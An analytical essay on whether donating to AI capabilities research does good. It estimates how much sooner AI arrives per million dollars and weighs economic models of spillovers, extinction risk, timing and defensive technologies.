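The 1.7-day estimate depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes his numbers as an illustration. He also assumes the elasticity. If returns didn't diminish (ε = 1), halving research would delay arrival to 23.4 months and an extra 1% would save 2.3 days. The growth of computing matters about as much. With no growth in computing and no diminishing returns, an extra 1% would save 5.4 days, because a developer that fell behind wouldn't have more powerful machines to help it catch up.

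The equation also gives some idea of how much one more researcher could speed up AI. An idea that makes all of a developer's research 1% more productive raises φ(F) directly, not through the square root, so AI arrives 3.4 days sooner, the same gain as from 2% more computing. Few people could achieve that alone, but the possibility is one reason developers pay the best researchers so much.

### What does $1 million buy?

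To convert days into dollars, we need a price for research computing. Anthropic spent about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month, on computing for research and internal use in the first half of 2026. We assume that a developer starts Gan's 18 months spending at that rate, and that an extra dollar buys as much computing as its average dollar. We also assume that all of the extra money adds to what the developer would have spent, and that this developer is the leader, so the date it builds AI is the date AI first arrives anywhere.

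The total bill then depends on how the price of computing changes. If the price stays the same while the quantity of computing doubles every six months, the developer spends about $61 billion over the period. An extra 1% of computing costs $606 million and saves 1.7 days, so $1 million brings the final milestone forward by four minutes. If computing gets cheaper as fast as the quantity grows, spending stays at $1 billion a month, or $18 billion in total. An extra 1% then costs $180 million, and $1 million saves 13.5 minutes.

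| Research elasticity | Arrival if research is halved | Saved by 1% more research computing | Saved by $1 million, constant price | Saved by $1 million, falling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.6 months | 1.1 days | 2.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 0.5 (Gan's assumption) | 22.1 months | 1.7 days | 4 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| 1 (no diminishing returns) | 23.4 months | 2.3 days | 5.4 minutes | 18 minutes |

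Quadrupling the elasticity only about doubles the time saved, because a higher elasticity also makes research speed up more as computing grows, which helps a slower developer catch up.

These estimates are probably too high. If only 5% of the money is additional, as in the invented capabilities example at the start, four minutes become 12 seconds and 13.5 minutes become 41 seconds. Scarce chips would reduce the figures further, as would larger budgets, which may well be much larger by the time AI can automate machine-learning engineering. If spending on research computing is ten times as high by then, each figure in the last two columns falls to a tenth.

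Money for a developer in second place may not make AI arrive any sooner. The median recent lead was about seven weeks, and a company that far behind would still finish after the leader if it gained 1.7 days. Its money could make AI arrive sooner only if the leader learns from its research or speeds up because the gap is closing.

Bringing AI forward by even a few seconds or minutes per million dollars can matter more than the money itself. If AI arriving a month earlier made the world $1 trillion better or worse off, arriving four minutes earlier would make it about $91 million better or worse off.

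### Did early money matter more?

The calculation above is for money added to an industry that already spends enormous sums. Earlier money might have done much more. Under Gan's square-root rule, an extra chip adds about ten times as much research effort for a developer with 1,000 chips as for one with 100,000. But chips were slower and computing was more expensive in the early years. If a dollar now buys more than ten times as much computing as it did then, the later dollar adds more research effort in this example.

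The stronger argument for early money is that it can decide which ideas get tried and whether a company survives long enough to attract other investors. An equation about computing power leaves out both effects.

OpenAI's early history is the best-known test of the argument. The company was still a nonprofit when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended granting it $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership rather than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with another director. Open Philanthropy also noted that OpenAI had significant funding from other sources.

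In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the EA Forum, a commenter who had looked through messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without Open Philanthropy's grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have held its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit arm earlier. Alternatively, its first donors might have given more. If OpenAI would have raised money earlier without the grant, the grant may have delayed much larger sums from commercial investors.

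Another commenter objected that OpenAI needed an impressive result before its money ran out, or Microsoft might never have invested $1 billion. He compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of winning. In this comparison, the effect of the $30 million grant depends on how much other funding OpenAI has. With no other money, the grant buys 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one winner. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, the grant adds about 9.5 percentage points to that chance. If it could afford 1,000, the grant adds about a thousandth of a percentage point.

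OpenAI's founding donors had pledged up to $1 billion, which would put OpenAI near the last case if they had been willing to pay the full amount when asked. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, added in the discussion that a company can also have a modest result, and can then often raise a modest sum at a lower valuation and try again. They had watched Vicarious raise several rounds of funding on a good story and small milestones. On balance, the $30 million probably had little effect on when large language models arrived, though more than the same amount would have today.

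The grant may have helped OpenAI in ways that had little to do with money. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a blog post from the time, notes that $30 million was only about 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment and concludes that OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, namely a respected funder's support for its claim to be a safety project. If that support made it easier to hire researchers who cared about safety, the grant could have affected capabilities more than the money alone would have, though the effect would be very hard to measure.

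The effect of Anthropic's first investors is harder to judge. The company raised $580 million in 2022, much of it from people who liked its emphasis on safety. That was only about 0.4% of everything it had raised by June 2026, but it came when the company had no product and few investors had much reason to fund one. Without it, Anthropic might have found the money elsewhere, grown more slowly or closed. Its founders had come from OpenAI, and some would presumably have kept building large models for another employer. The money probably affected how many companies competed to develop AI more than whether any did.

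The largest claims are about the idea behind these companies rather than any single payment. In the late 2010s, OpenAI had far fewer resources than Google, but it bet that language models would become much more capable if it simply made them bigger and trained them on more text. Some observers think no company with enough money was interested in trying this at the time. One informal guess is that systems like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later without OpenAI's bet. Its author calls it eyeballing, and there is no calculation behind it. Another guess is that without the writers who first persuaded technologists to take superintelligence seriously, AI would be only six months to a year behind.

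Sceptics of the longer delays point out that models were already getting bigger and chips cheaper. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the remaining step was to build a very large one. A delay of seven years is hard to believe, because the cost of trying fell each year and by the end a much smaller company could have afforded it. A delay of a year or two is easier to accept, because large companies sometimes leave a good idea unused when it doesn't fit their existing business.

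The delay from a late start also shrinks over time. Gan's equation describes a later period, but it can illustrate this. If a developer does no capabilities research for the first 12 months while its computing power keeps growing, it reaches the final milestone after 23.2 months instead of 18. Starting 12 months late delays the milestone by only 5.2 months because the developer begins with four times as much computing power as it would have had a year earlier.

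That catch-up depends on someone building the chips anyway. Before ChatGPT, much of the demand for graphics processors came from video games and cryptocurrency, and it's doubtful that these alone would have paid for today's data centres. If early believers in language models also brought forward the boom in chips, then without those believers, work on language models would have started later and had less computing power available for catching up.

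## Does the market develop AI capabilities too slowly or too fast?

A million dollars of capabilities funding makes AI arrive minutes sooner, which is worth funding only if the world is better off having AI sooner. Companies choose their pace for profit, so they move too slowly if most of the benefit of their research goes to other people, and too fast if they profit mainly by taking customers from each other or if their products endanger people who have no say in the matter.

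### Knowledge that others can copy

Nelson (1959), in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, argued that companies do too little basic research because the results often prove useful in another industry. A chemicals firm that discovers something useful mainly to aircraft makers will struggle to profit from it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, added that knowledge is hard to sell because a buyer can't tell what a secret process is worth until the seller explains it, and by then the buyer already has it.

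It is hard to measure how much research this discourages, because a rival's research gives a company knowledge it can use but also leads to better products that take away its customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated these effects by measuring how much companies overlapped in the fields where they took out patents and in the industries where they sold. IBM and Intel, for example, worked on similar technology but mostly sold different things, so Intel's research could help IBM without taking many of its sales. The study covered about 700 American companies from 1981 to 2001 and used changes in research tax credits to help separate cause from coincidence. An extra $100 of research brought the company that paid for it about $21 a year, while the economy as a whole gained about $55.

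*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) avoids tracing individual spillovers by looking at the whole economy. If the United States stopped all research for a year, it would save the cost of that research, about 2.7% of national income. But it would also miss a year of growth, about 1.8%, and income would stay 1.8% lower in every later year. At a 5% annual discount rate, that lasting loss is worth 0.018 ÷ 0.05, or 36% of one year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives about $13 of benefit for each dollar of research.

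Including investment in the new machines and buildings that new ideas require raises the cost to 6.7% of income. Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), a blog post about the paper, puts the benefit in that case at $5.30 per dollar, equivalent to a return of 27% a year. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, reports a range of $4 to $20 from the paper's different versions.

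These are averages for all research, and the next dollar for AI may bring much less. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, one more dollar adds half as much as the average dollar, so $5.30 would fall to about $2.65. If only 5% of a donation to an AI developer were additional, as in the invented example at the start, the gain would be about 13 cents per dollar given.

### Two companies chasing one patent

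Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, studied companies racing to make the same discovery when only the winner gets paid. Each company ignores how its own spending lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so together they spend too much.

In a hypothetical example, a patent is worth $100 million both to its owner and to society. Each of two companies can spend $30 million on a project that has a 50% chance of producing the invention. If both succeed, a coin toss decides who gets the patent.

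| Projects | Total cost | Chance of the invention | Expected benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $30 million | 50% | $50 million | $20 million |
| Two | $60 million | 75% | $75 million | $15 million |

One project is best for society, because the second costs $30 million and adds only $25 million of expected benefit. The second company still goes ahead because it has a 37.5% chance of getting the patent, so it expects $37.5 million in revenue and $7.5 million in profit. Of that revenue, $12.5 million is taken from the first company, which would have expected $50 million if it had been alone. This is called business stealing, and it leads the two companies to spend twice as much on research as they should.

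Spillovers can reverse the result. Suppose the invention is worth $200 million to society because other companies learn from it, but the patent still earns its owner only $100 million. The second project now adds $50 million of expected benefit and is well worth its cost. If each project cost $40 million, the second company would expect only $37.5 million in revenue and would stay out, so society would get too little research.

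In *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) showed that an industry can spend too much on research and still make too little progress, because companies duplicate each other's work. AI companies could in principle be in this position, since several of them train very similar models from scratch and keep their methods secret from each other.

### Copying and business stealing in AI

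Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which suggests that spillovers in AI are large. Rivals can read published papers, hire a leading company's staff, or train models on the answers of a better one. Users benefit too, because free models of similar quality push down the price of paid ones. A company that spends heavily to develop a new capability might have only a few months before others offer something close to it.

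However, the lag shows only how soon other companies have a capability, not whether they got it from the leader. Some of them would have reached it at about the same time without any help, since they buy the same chips and try similar ideas. In those cases, the leader gave them very little, and a short lag mainly indicates that the companies are duplicating each other's work.

Developers also gain from being in the lead, partly by taking customers from rivals. A new model typically tops Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. Suppose it earns $2 billion in that time, including $1.5 billion from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival. The developer then has good reason to spend up to $2 billion on getting there first. Society gains the benefit to new customers plus the improvement in quality for those who switched, but only for the weeks before another company catches up.

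Companies do expect very large profits. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use the capital spending of five big technology companies, about $380 billion in 2025, to estimate how much more productive the AI sector would have to become for such spending to break even. They get a factor of about 2.7. Depending on how many further jumps of this size follow, the American economy would grow by an extra 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030. But their model treats the AI sector as a single investor maximising the sector's total profit. If the companies are spending partly to take customers from each other, they will invest more than that total profit would justify, and the true productivity gain will be smaller than the estimate.

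No one can say yet which force is stronger in AI. An estimate would require data on how many customers switch when the lead changes, and developers don't publish that data. Bloom and colleagues' method needs patent and sales data from hundreds of companies over many years, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and they have been selling models for only a few years. The best guess from older evidence is that companies underinvest in the ordinary benefits of AI, such as better software and medical tools. The evidence for that guess is weaker for a race between near-identical models than for basic science.

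### How much danger is faster growth worth?

None of these estimates allows for the possibility that a new technology kills its users. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Summers) asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the wealth AI might bring. In his main comparison, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone when people first use it.

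The answer depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich the person already is. When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, which fits American estimates of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. With γ at 2, this puts an average American's wellbeing at 6 out of a maximum of 7, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth.

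| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Each percentage is the highest risk of extinction at which using AI is better than never using it. The 4.9% comes from adding up everyone's discounted future wellbeing. In Jones's units, the future is worth 325 without AI and 342 with AI if humanity survives. Since 325 is 95.1% of 342, using AI is worthwhile only if the chance of survival is above 95.1%. Slides for a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), give the cutoff as "2% or less" for γ of both 2 and 3, but the earlier paper supports that only for a γ of 3.

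The last column is much higher because the gains from living longer don't run into the ceiling. More money adds little for someone who is already rich, but another hundred years of life adds a great deal. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and even the most cautious person in the table would accept a risk of more than one in four for that.

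These cutoffs change a lot when the inputs change. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI carries a risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility and a risk of 1% a year, it is best to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 33% total chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, it is best not to use AI at all. The cutoffs are just as sensitive to the growth rate. Jones points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) that American growth stayed at about 2% through 150 years of electricity, engines and computers, and that AI might do no more than keep it there. If AI raised growth to only 3%, the 4.9% in the table would fall to 1.5%.

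Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because it also prevents all later generations from existing, and they would accept less risk than the table shows. Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, but if AI also halves the death rate, it can rise above 90%, because later generations would live longer too. That figure depends on counting a larger population as a benefit in itself, which many people reject.

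### Can speed make the future safer?

Jones assumes that a world without AI carries no extinction risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. If the danger depends on which technologies exist, the total risk grows with each year people spend at a risky stage. Suppose a stage carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. If it lasts 20 years, the total chance is 18%. Getting through it in ten years reduces that to 9.6%.

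This helps only if a safer stage follows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect one because richer people are willing to give up more for safety. In their model, the yearly risk is

**δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β**

A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption left after sacrifices for safety, and δ̄ is a constant. Better technology raises the risk and sacrifices lower it. In the model, β is assumed to be larger than α, so a society could lower its risk by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. When people are poor, they give up nothing and the risk rises. Once they are rich enough, they cut x fast enough to outweigh the effect of rising A, and the risk falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, so that the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough.

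In their simulation, the risk today is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in every technology at once raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high.

The result assumes that the danger comes from having a technology rather than from developing it. If each invention instead carries a fixed risk when someone first tries it, going faster brings the same risks closer together but leaves the total risk unchanged. Jones's model of AI works this way. If rushing makes each invention more dangerous, going faster raises the total risk unless society responds with enough extra safety spending. Many worries about AI concern the development of the first very capable system, so they fit these two cases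 better than the case where the danger comes from having the technology.

The argument also requires every technology to speed up together, which a donation to an AI developer doesn't achieve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve at a fixed pace, however fast dangerous technology advances. If the danger grows with the square root of time, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving for good. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, protection never catches up and the chance is zero. They also assume that governments respond sensibly to risk, and accept that bad enough policy would overturn their conclusion. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that if an AI's goals become fixed before people recognise the danger, the new wealth may come too late to pay for any protection.

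### Waiting to learn about harm

Society may also learn more about a technology's dangers over time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries decide when to adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as people become more confident that it is safe. Companies adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage they might cause.

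Delay is most valuable when the harm can't be undone. In a hypothetical example, a new AI system has an 80% chance of benefiting society by $10 billion a year and a 20% chance of costing it $15 billion a year. At a 5% discount rate, the present value is a gain of $200 billion in the good case and a loss of $300 billion in the bad one, so adopting the system now is worth $100 billion on average. If waiting a year would reveal which case is true, society could adopt the system only if it were safe, and waiting would be worth $152 billion. But if people could switch off a harmful system after one year, the loss in the bad case would be only $15 billion, and adopting the system now would be worth $157 billion, slightly more than waiting.

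Acemoglu and Lensman also find that slower adoption can be better when a technology improves faster. If the possible damage grows with what the technology can do, rapid progress makes a mistake more harmful.

Their argument assumes that society learns about AI's harms by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that people may discover a system's harms only by using it. If nobody learned anything during the wait in the example above, waiting would only postpone the $100 billion. Gans's point seems right for ordinary problems, such as chatbots that give bad legal advice, because they show up in use and a company can fix them. It is much less convincing for an open-weight model that can help someone design a virus, since nobody can recall the copies.

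Both papers are about when to use AI rather than when to invent it. But companies release new models soon after building them, so faster research usually leads to earlier use. Faster research would do little harm if governments could reliably hold back a finished system until they understood it.

### The people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case for speed. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then lengthen people's lives on average as long as the chance that it kills everyone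 is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom also lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances, a delay is often worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. Long delays make sense mainly when the risk is high and falling slowly, because a short wait is enough if it falls quickly and waiting achieves little if it barely falls. In many cases, he thinks the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. A donor could accept that plan and still doubt that competing companies would pause.

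Bostrom's model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which leaves people an average of 40 years to live. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are in little danger until they are old. A year's delay would therefore lead to about a third as many deaths as the constant rate implies, and fewer still if ordinary medicine improved in the meantime.

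In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is older than most of the people Bostrom's argument is meant to help, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In a reply under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the discussion site LessWrong, Bostrom appears to have written that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

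### When is a day sooner worth having?

A donation to an AI developer makes AI arrive slightly sooner, but doesn't determine whether the world uses it. If AI halved the number of deaths, having it a day earlier would save about 85,000 lives, or 81,000 on average if there was a 5% chance that it killed everyone instead. But it would also leave one less day for safety research. If an extra year of research would lower the risk by half a percentage point, losing a day would raise it by about 0.0014 points. Across 8.2 billion people, that is about 110,000 expected deaths, so in this example getting AI a day sooner does more harm than good.

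We can make the same comparison with Jones's inputs, which also count wealth and the length of the lives lost. In the table, the cutoff is the highest risk at which getting AI a day sooner is better, assuming that waiting would not make AI safer. The "break-even safety gain" drops that assumption. It is the number of percentage points by which a year of waiting would have to reduce a 5% risk to cancel the benefit of speed.

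| Risk aversion (γ) | What AI brings | Highest risk at which sooner is better | Break-even safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growth of 10% | 40% | 0.64 points |
| 2 | Growth of 10% | 10% | 0.10 points |
| 3 | Growth of 10% | 6% | 0.01 points |
| 1 | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 61% | 1.04 points |
| 2 | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 33% | 0.55 points |
| 3 | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 30% | 0.49 points |

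The risk cutoffs are higher than Jones's because never using AI avoids the danger, while delaying it by a day only postpones the danger. For example, with γ at 2 and a risk of 7%, the world would be better off never using AI, but if it will use AI anyway, starting slightly sooner is better than starting slightly later.

Extra capabilities funding therefore has positive social value for someone who expects AI to make people much healthier, puts the risk of extinction at around 5%, and thinks waiting a year would lower that risk by less than about half a percentage point. For someone who counts only people alive today, as Bostrom does, that threshold rises to about 0.65 points at actual death rates, or 2.3 points at his constant rate. For someone who expects mainly greater wealth and has a γ of 2 or 3, the funding is harmful unless waiting barely reduces the risk. When γ is 2, even a reduction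 from 5% to 4% over ten years of waiting would cancel the benefit.

For people who care most about humanity's long-term survival, wealth and longer lives matter little beside the risk of extinction. They should want AI sooner only if that would reduce other extinction risks by more than it would increase the risk from AI itself. If those other risks came to 0.1% a year and AI would end them all, waiting a year would be better if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

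These conclusions hold whether a donation speeds up AI by a year or a minute, because the benefit and the added danger shrink in the same proportion. They depend far more on how quickly waiting makes AI safer, which nobody has measured.

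## Which AI capabilities would the market leave undeveloped?

A donor who is unsure whether the world should have AI sooner can fund one particular use instead of speeding up all of it. Companies care far more about some uses than others. A tool that writes software has customers in almost every industry, while a tool that checks whether a country is keeping to an arms treaty has a few governments as possible buyers, and perhaps none until somebody signs a treaty. An extra million dollars makes almost no difference to the software tool, but it might pay for a large part of all the work on the treaty tool.

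### When profit favours the wrong technology

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) examines which kinds of research companies choose to do, whereas economic studies usually examine how much they do. In Acemoglu's model, scientists choose between two technologies that do similar jobs and pick the one that earns more. The more profitable technology may not be the one that does more good, because it may harm people who have no part in buying it, or its sellers may be able to charge far more than it costs to make. Prestige can also skew the choice, since Acemoglu thinks many AI researchers most admire systems that match people at a task, which draws them towards replacing workers rather than helping them. Progress in a field also makes further progress there easier, so a small bias can grow.

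The cost to society of replacing workers depends on what else they could do. Acemoglu uses an estimate from past studies that people who lose their jobs earn about 15% less afterwards. Suppose a company pays $100 a day to someone whose next-best job would pay $85. A machine that does the work for $90 a day saves the company $10, but society spends $90 to free up labour worth only $85 elsewhere, so it loses $5.

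Acemoglu estimated the size of the bias in three areas. The table's third column shows how much lower the ratio of the first technology to the second would be if people chose that ratio to benefit society.

| Technologies | Source of the bias | Best ratio, compared with the market's | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation and tools that make workers more productive | Pay above the next-best job | 18–21% lower | About 1% |
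| Treating disease and preventing it | Higher profit margins on treatments | 55–57% lower | 5–6% of health care |
| Fossil-fuel and cleaner car technology | Climate damage in the United States | 43–56% lower | 2–3% |

He asks readers to treat these numbers with "ample caution". If only half of workers earn more than they could elsewhere, the loss from automation falls to 0.2%. The automation estimate also uses patents from 1986 to 2015, which makes it weak evidence about language models.

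Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They think companies build too little AI that makes people's skills more valuable. They imagine one tool that lets "any kid with a screwdriver" service an aircraft and another that helps trained mechanics diagnose faults. They argue that an airline might prefer the first tool even if it lowered productivity, because mechanics who are easy to replace can't bargain for a share of the profits. Developers have their own reasons to favour automation, since the leading firms already sell it and many start-ups hope to sell to those firms. But Acemoglu and colleagues describe their view of what companies are adopting as an "informal assessment".

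In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans replies that it is very hard to tell in advance which technologies will help workers. An AI teaching aid might make trained teachers more valuable, or it might let less skilled people do the job and lower teachers' pay. Teaching everyone to read also made literacy less scarce, and he doesn't recall anyone calling that bad for workers. He also finds it hard to see what the market is failing to price. The 15% pay gap partly answers this, but it supports only a modest bias. Donors have a stronger case when they can name a specific tool and explain why nobody else will pay for it.

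### Protective technologies first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed reducing the risk of human extinction through differential technological development, which means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, for example, he wanted faster work on vaccines and slower work on biological weapons. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because some people would always get around a ban. But he thought people could still affect how fast each technology developed and which came first.

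Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds several problems with the proposal. He points out that law and public opinion can change a technology's commercial potential. His tentative example is nuclear power, where opponents may have made some kinds of reactor too expensive to develop without getting them banned. Additionality can therefore change too. If a new law made developers pay for break-ins by their models, they would have to test for hacking ability themselves, and a donor's money for such tests would add less.

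Nielsen also doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield protects the country beneath it, but could also let that country attack first with less fear of retaliation. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, or might let companies and governments control the people who have them. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, partly because it could help people build defences against tiny self-replicating machines. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. He concludes that independent people should keep re-examining these judgements, which seems wise for any donor whose grants run for several years.

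Companies make products safer without outside help when customers can see the danger and bear it themselves. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, crashed three times in its first year and never really recovered. Other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Nielsen argues that this process works badly when the harm is slow, is hard to measure, or falls on people who didn't buy the product. Tools that protect against those harms are the most likely to lack customers.

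### Speeding up some kinds of AI and holding back others

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from the research group Forethought, applies Bostrom's idea to AI itself. Forethought considers AI research the most dangerous ability for an AI to have, because a system that could do it might improve AI faster than people could react. It proposes that only an international project be allowed to train very large models that automate AI research or create other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered viruses. Companies could still train equally large models for other purposes, under close supervision.

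Governments would encourage AI that helps people forecast events, compare policies, think through ethical questions and reach agreements. They could pay for this with grants, prizes or an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy something if anyone builds it.

Forethought accepts that regulators might miss some dangerous abilities, and that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things. One reader doubted that anyone could clearly separate AI research from other abilities. That doubt seems justified, because a model that writes excellent software can already do much of an AI researcher's work. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build such a model, so holding back AI research, the most dangerous ability, could also mean holding back software writing, one of the most profitable.

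A private donor can do little to slow the development of any capability, but can still speed up useful tools. According to Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), outside money might bring an obviously profitable use forward by only a few weeks or months, but might bring forward tools that companies have little reason to build by many months or even years. These figures are guesses, but the difference between them is plausible. A donor could pay people to collect training data, design a test of how well an AI negotiates, or make an existing tool easier to use. Even a small speed-up could matter if it gets a defence working before the threat it is meant to counter arrives.

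In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a broader case for defensive technology. He wants more air filtering, disease monitoring, secure software and openly published vaccines. He argues that when defence is easy, people don't need to hand power to a ruler who promises to protect them. Such projects often struggle to make money, he says, because many businesses profit by controlling something customers need, while he wants tools that nobody controls. Some open-source companies succeed, but he thinks other important projects will need continuing support from donors.

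Defensive technology can be profitable, though. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, has launched a programme inspired by Buterin's idea. If investors will fund a defensive start-up, a donor should look for a different one that they have turned down.

Buterin finds one objection most compelling: superintelligence may be only a few years away, too soon to build these defences. He therefore also supports making people legally liable for damage done with AI. If that weren't enough, he would require a control in industrial AI chips that lets international bodies shut down 90–99% of the world's computing power for a year or two. Liability might also create customers for defence, since he suggests applying it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them good reason to pay for security.

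### Two tools with few buyers

Forethought names two tools that companies have little reason to build, one for monitoring new diseases and one for checking treaties. The numbers below only illustrate how the formula applies to these tools.

A disease-monitoring system could search genetic sequences in sewage for signs of a new virus. Health agencies would buy it, but their budgets are small, and people who escape a pandemic don't pay for the system because they don't know it protected them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, and an early warning would prevent 1% of the damage if officials acted on it. Having the system for an extra year would be worth $1 billion if officials were certain to act, or $200 million if there were a 20% chance that they would. If $10 million of new work gets the system running six months sooner, that work is worth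 $100 million. If 60% of a grant funds work that would not have happened otherwise, each dollar granted produces $6 of benefit.

An AI inspector could examine a country's secret records and report only whether the country had kept its treaty promises. Rivals might then sign agreements they would otherwise reject for lack of trust. Suppose 90% of the money pays for work that would not otherwise happen, and $10 million of this new work gets the inspector ready a year sooner. If having it a year sooner creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a treaty worth $50 billion, the expected benefit is $50 million.

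| Invented case | Additionality | Time gained by $10 million of new work | Value of a year's head start | Impact per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease monitoring | 0.6 | 6 months | $200 million | $6.00 |
| Treaty checking | 0.9 | 1 year | $50 million | $4.50 |

Treaty checking produces less value per dollar even though more of the money is additional and each dollar gains more time. If the chance of a treaty were 1 in 10,000, the return would fall to 45 cents per dollar, and the donor would do better to keep the money. Companies avoid tools with few buyers, so more of a donor's money is additional, but the finished tool may go unused. A donor might therefore achieve more by paying a health department to try the system than by paying engineers to improve it.

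Both tools could also do harm that the table leaves out. An AI that recognises dangerous viruses might help someone design one, and Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small group seize and keep power.

### Should a careful company build frontier models?

Some people who worry about AI have helped start companies that build the most advanced models. They think somebody will build these models anyway and want the leading company to be a careful one. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, from the time of GPT-3, sets out their argument that if the careful companies slowed down, the lead would pass to companies that cared less about safety. The post compares two hypothetical outcomes, OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook reaching it in 2044. The writer thinks OpenAI would at least try whatever safety methods existed by then, even if they took extra time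 and money.

Supporters also expect a careful company to help safety researchers directly. A team inside a frontier developer can work on the newest models without asking an outsider for access. The company may also persuade rivals to adopt better rules, or help governments write them. Astral Codex Ten mentions one group that was trying to get developers to agree on a policy for publishing dangerous results, and says the companies were listening.

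The critics mainly object that even a careful company adds another competitor. The same post speculates that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one place, where they could check their work without hurrying. OpenAI's founders also talked about safety, but starting a second company probably set off a race with DeepMind. Several OpenAI safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, which presented itself as even more careful. Each group had understandable reasons, but the result was three competing companies instead of one.

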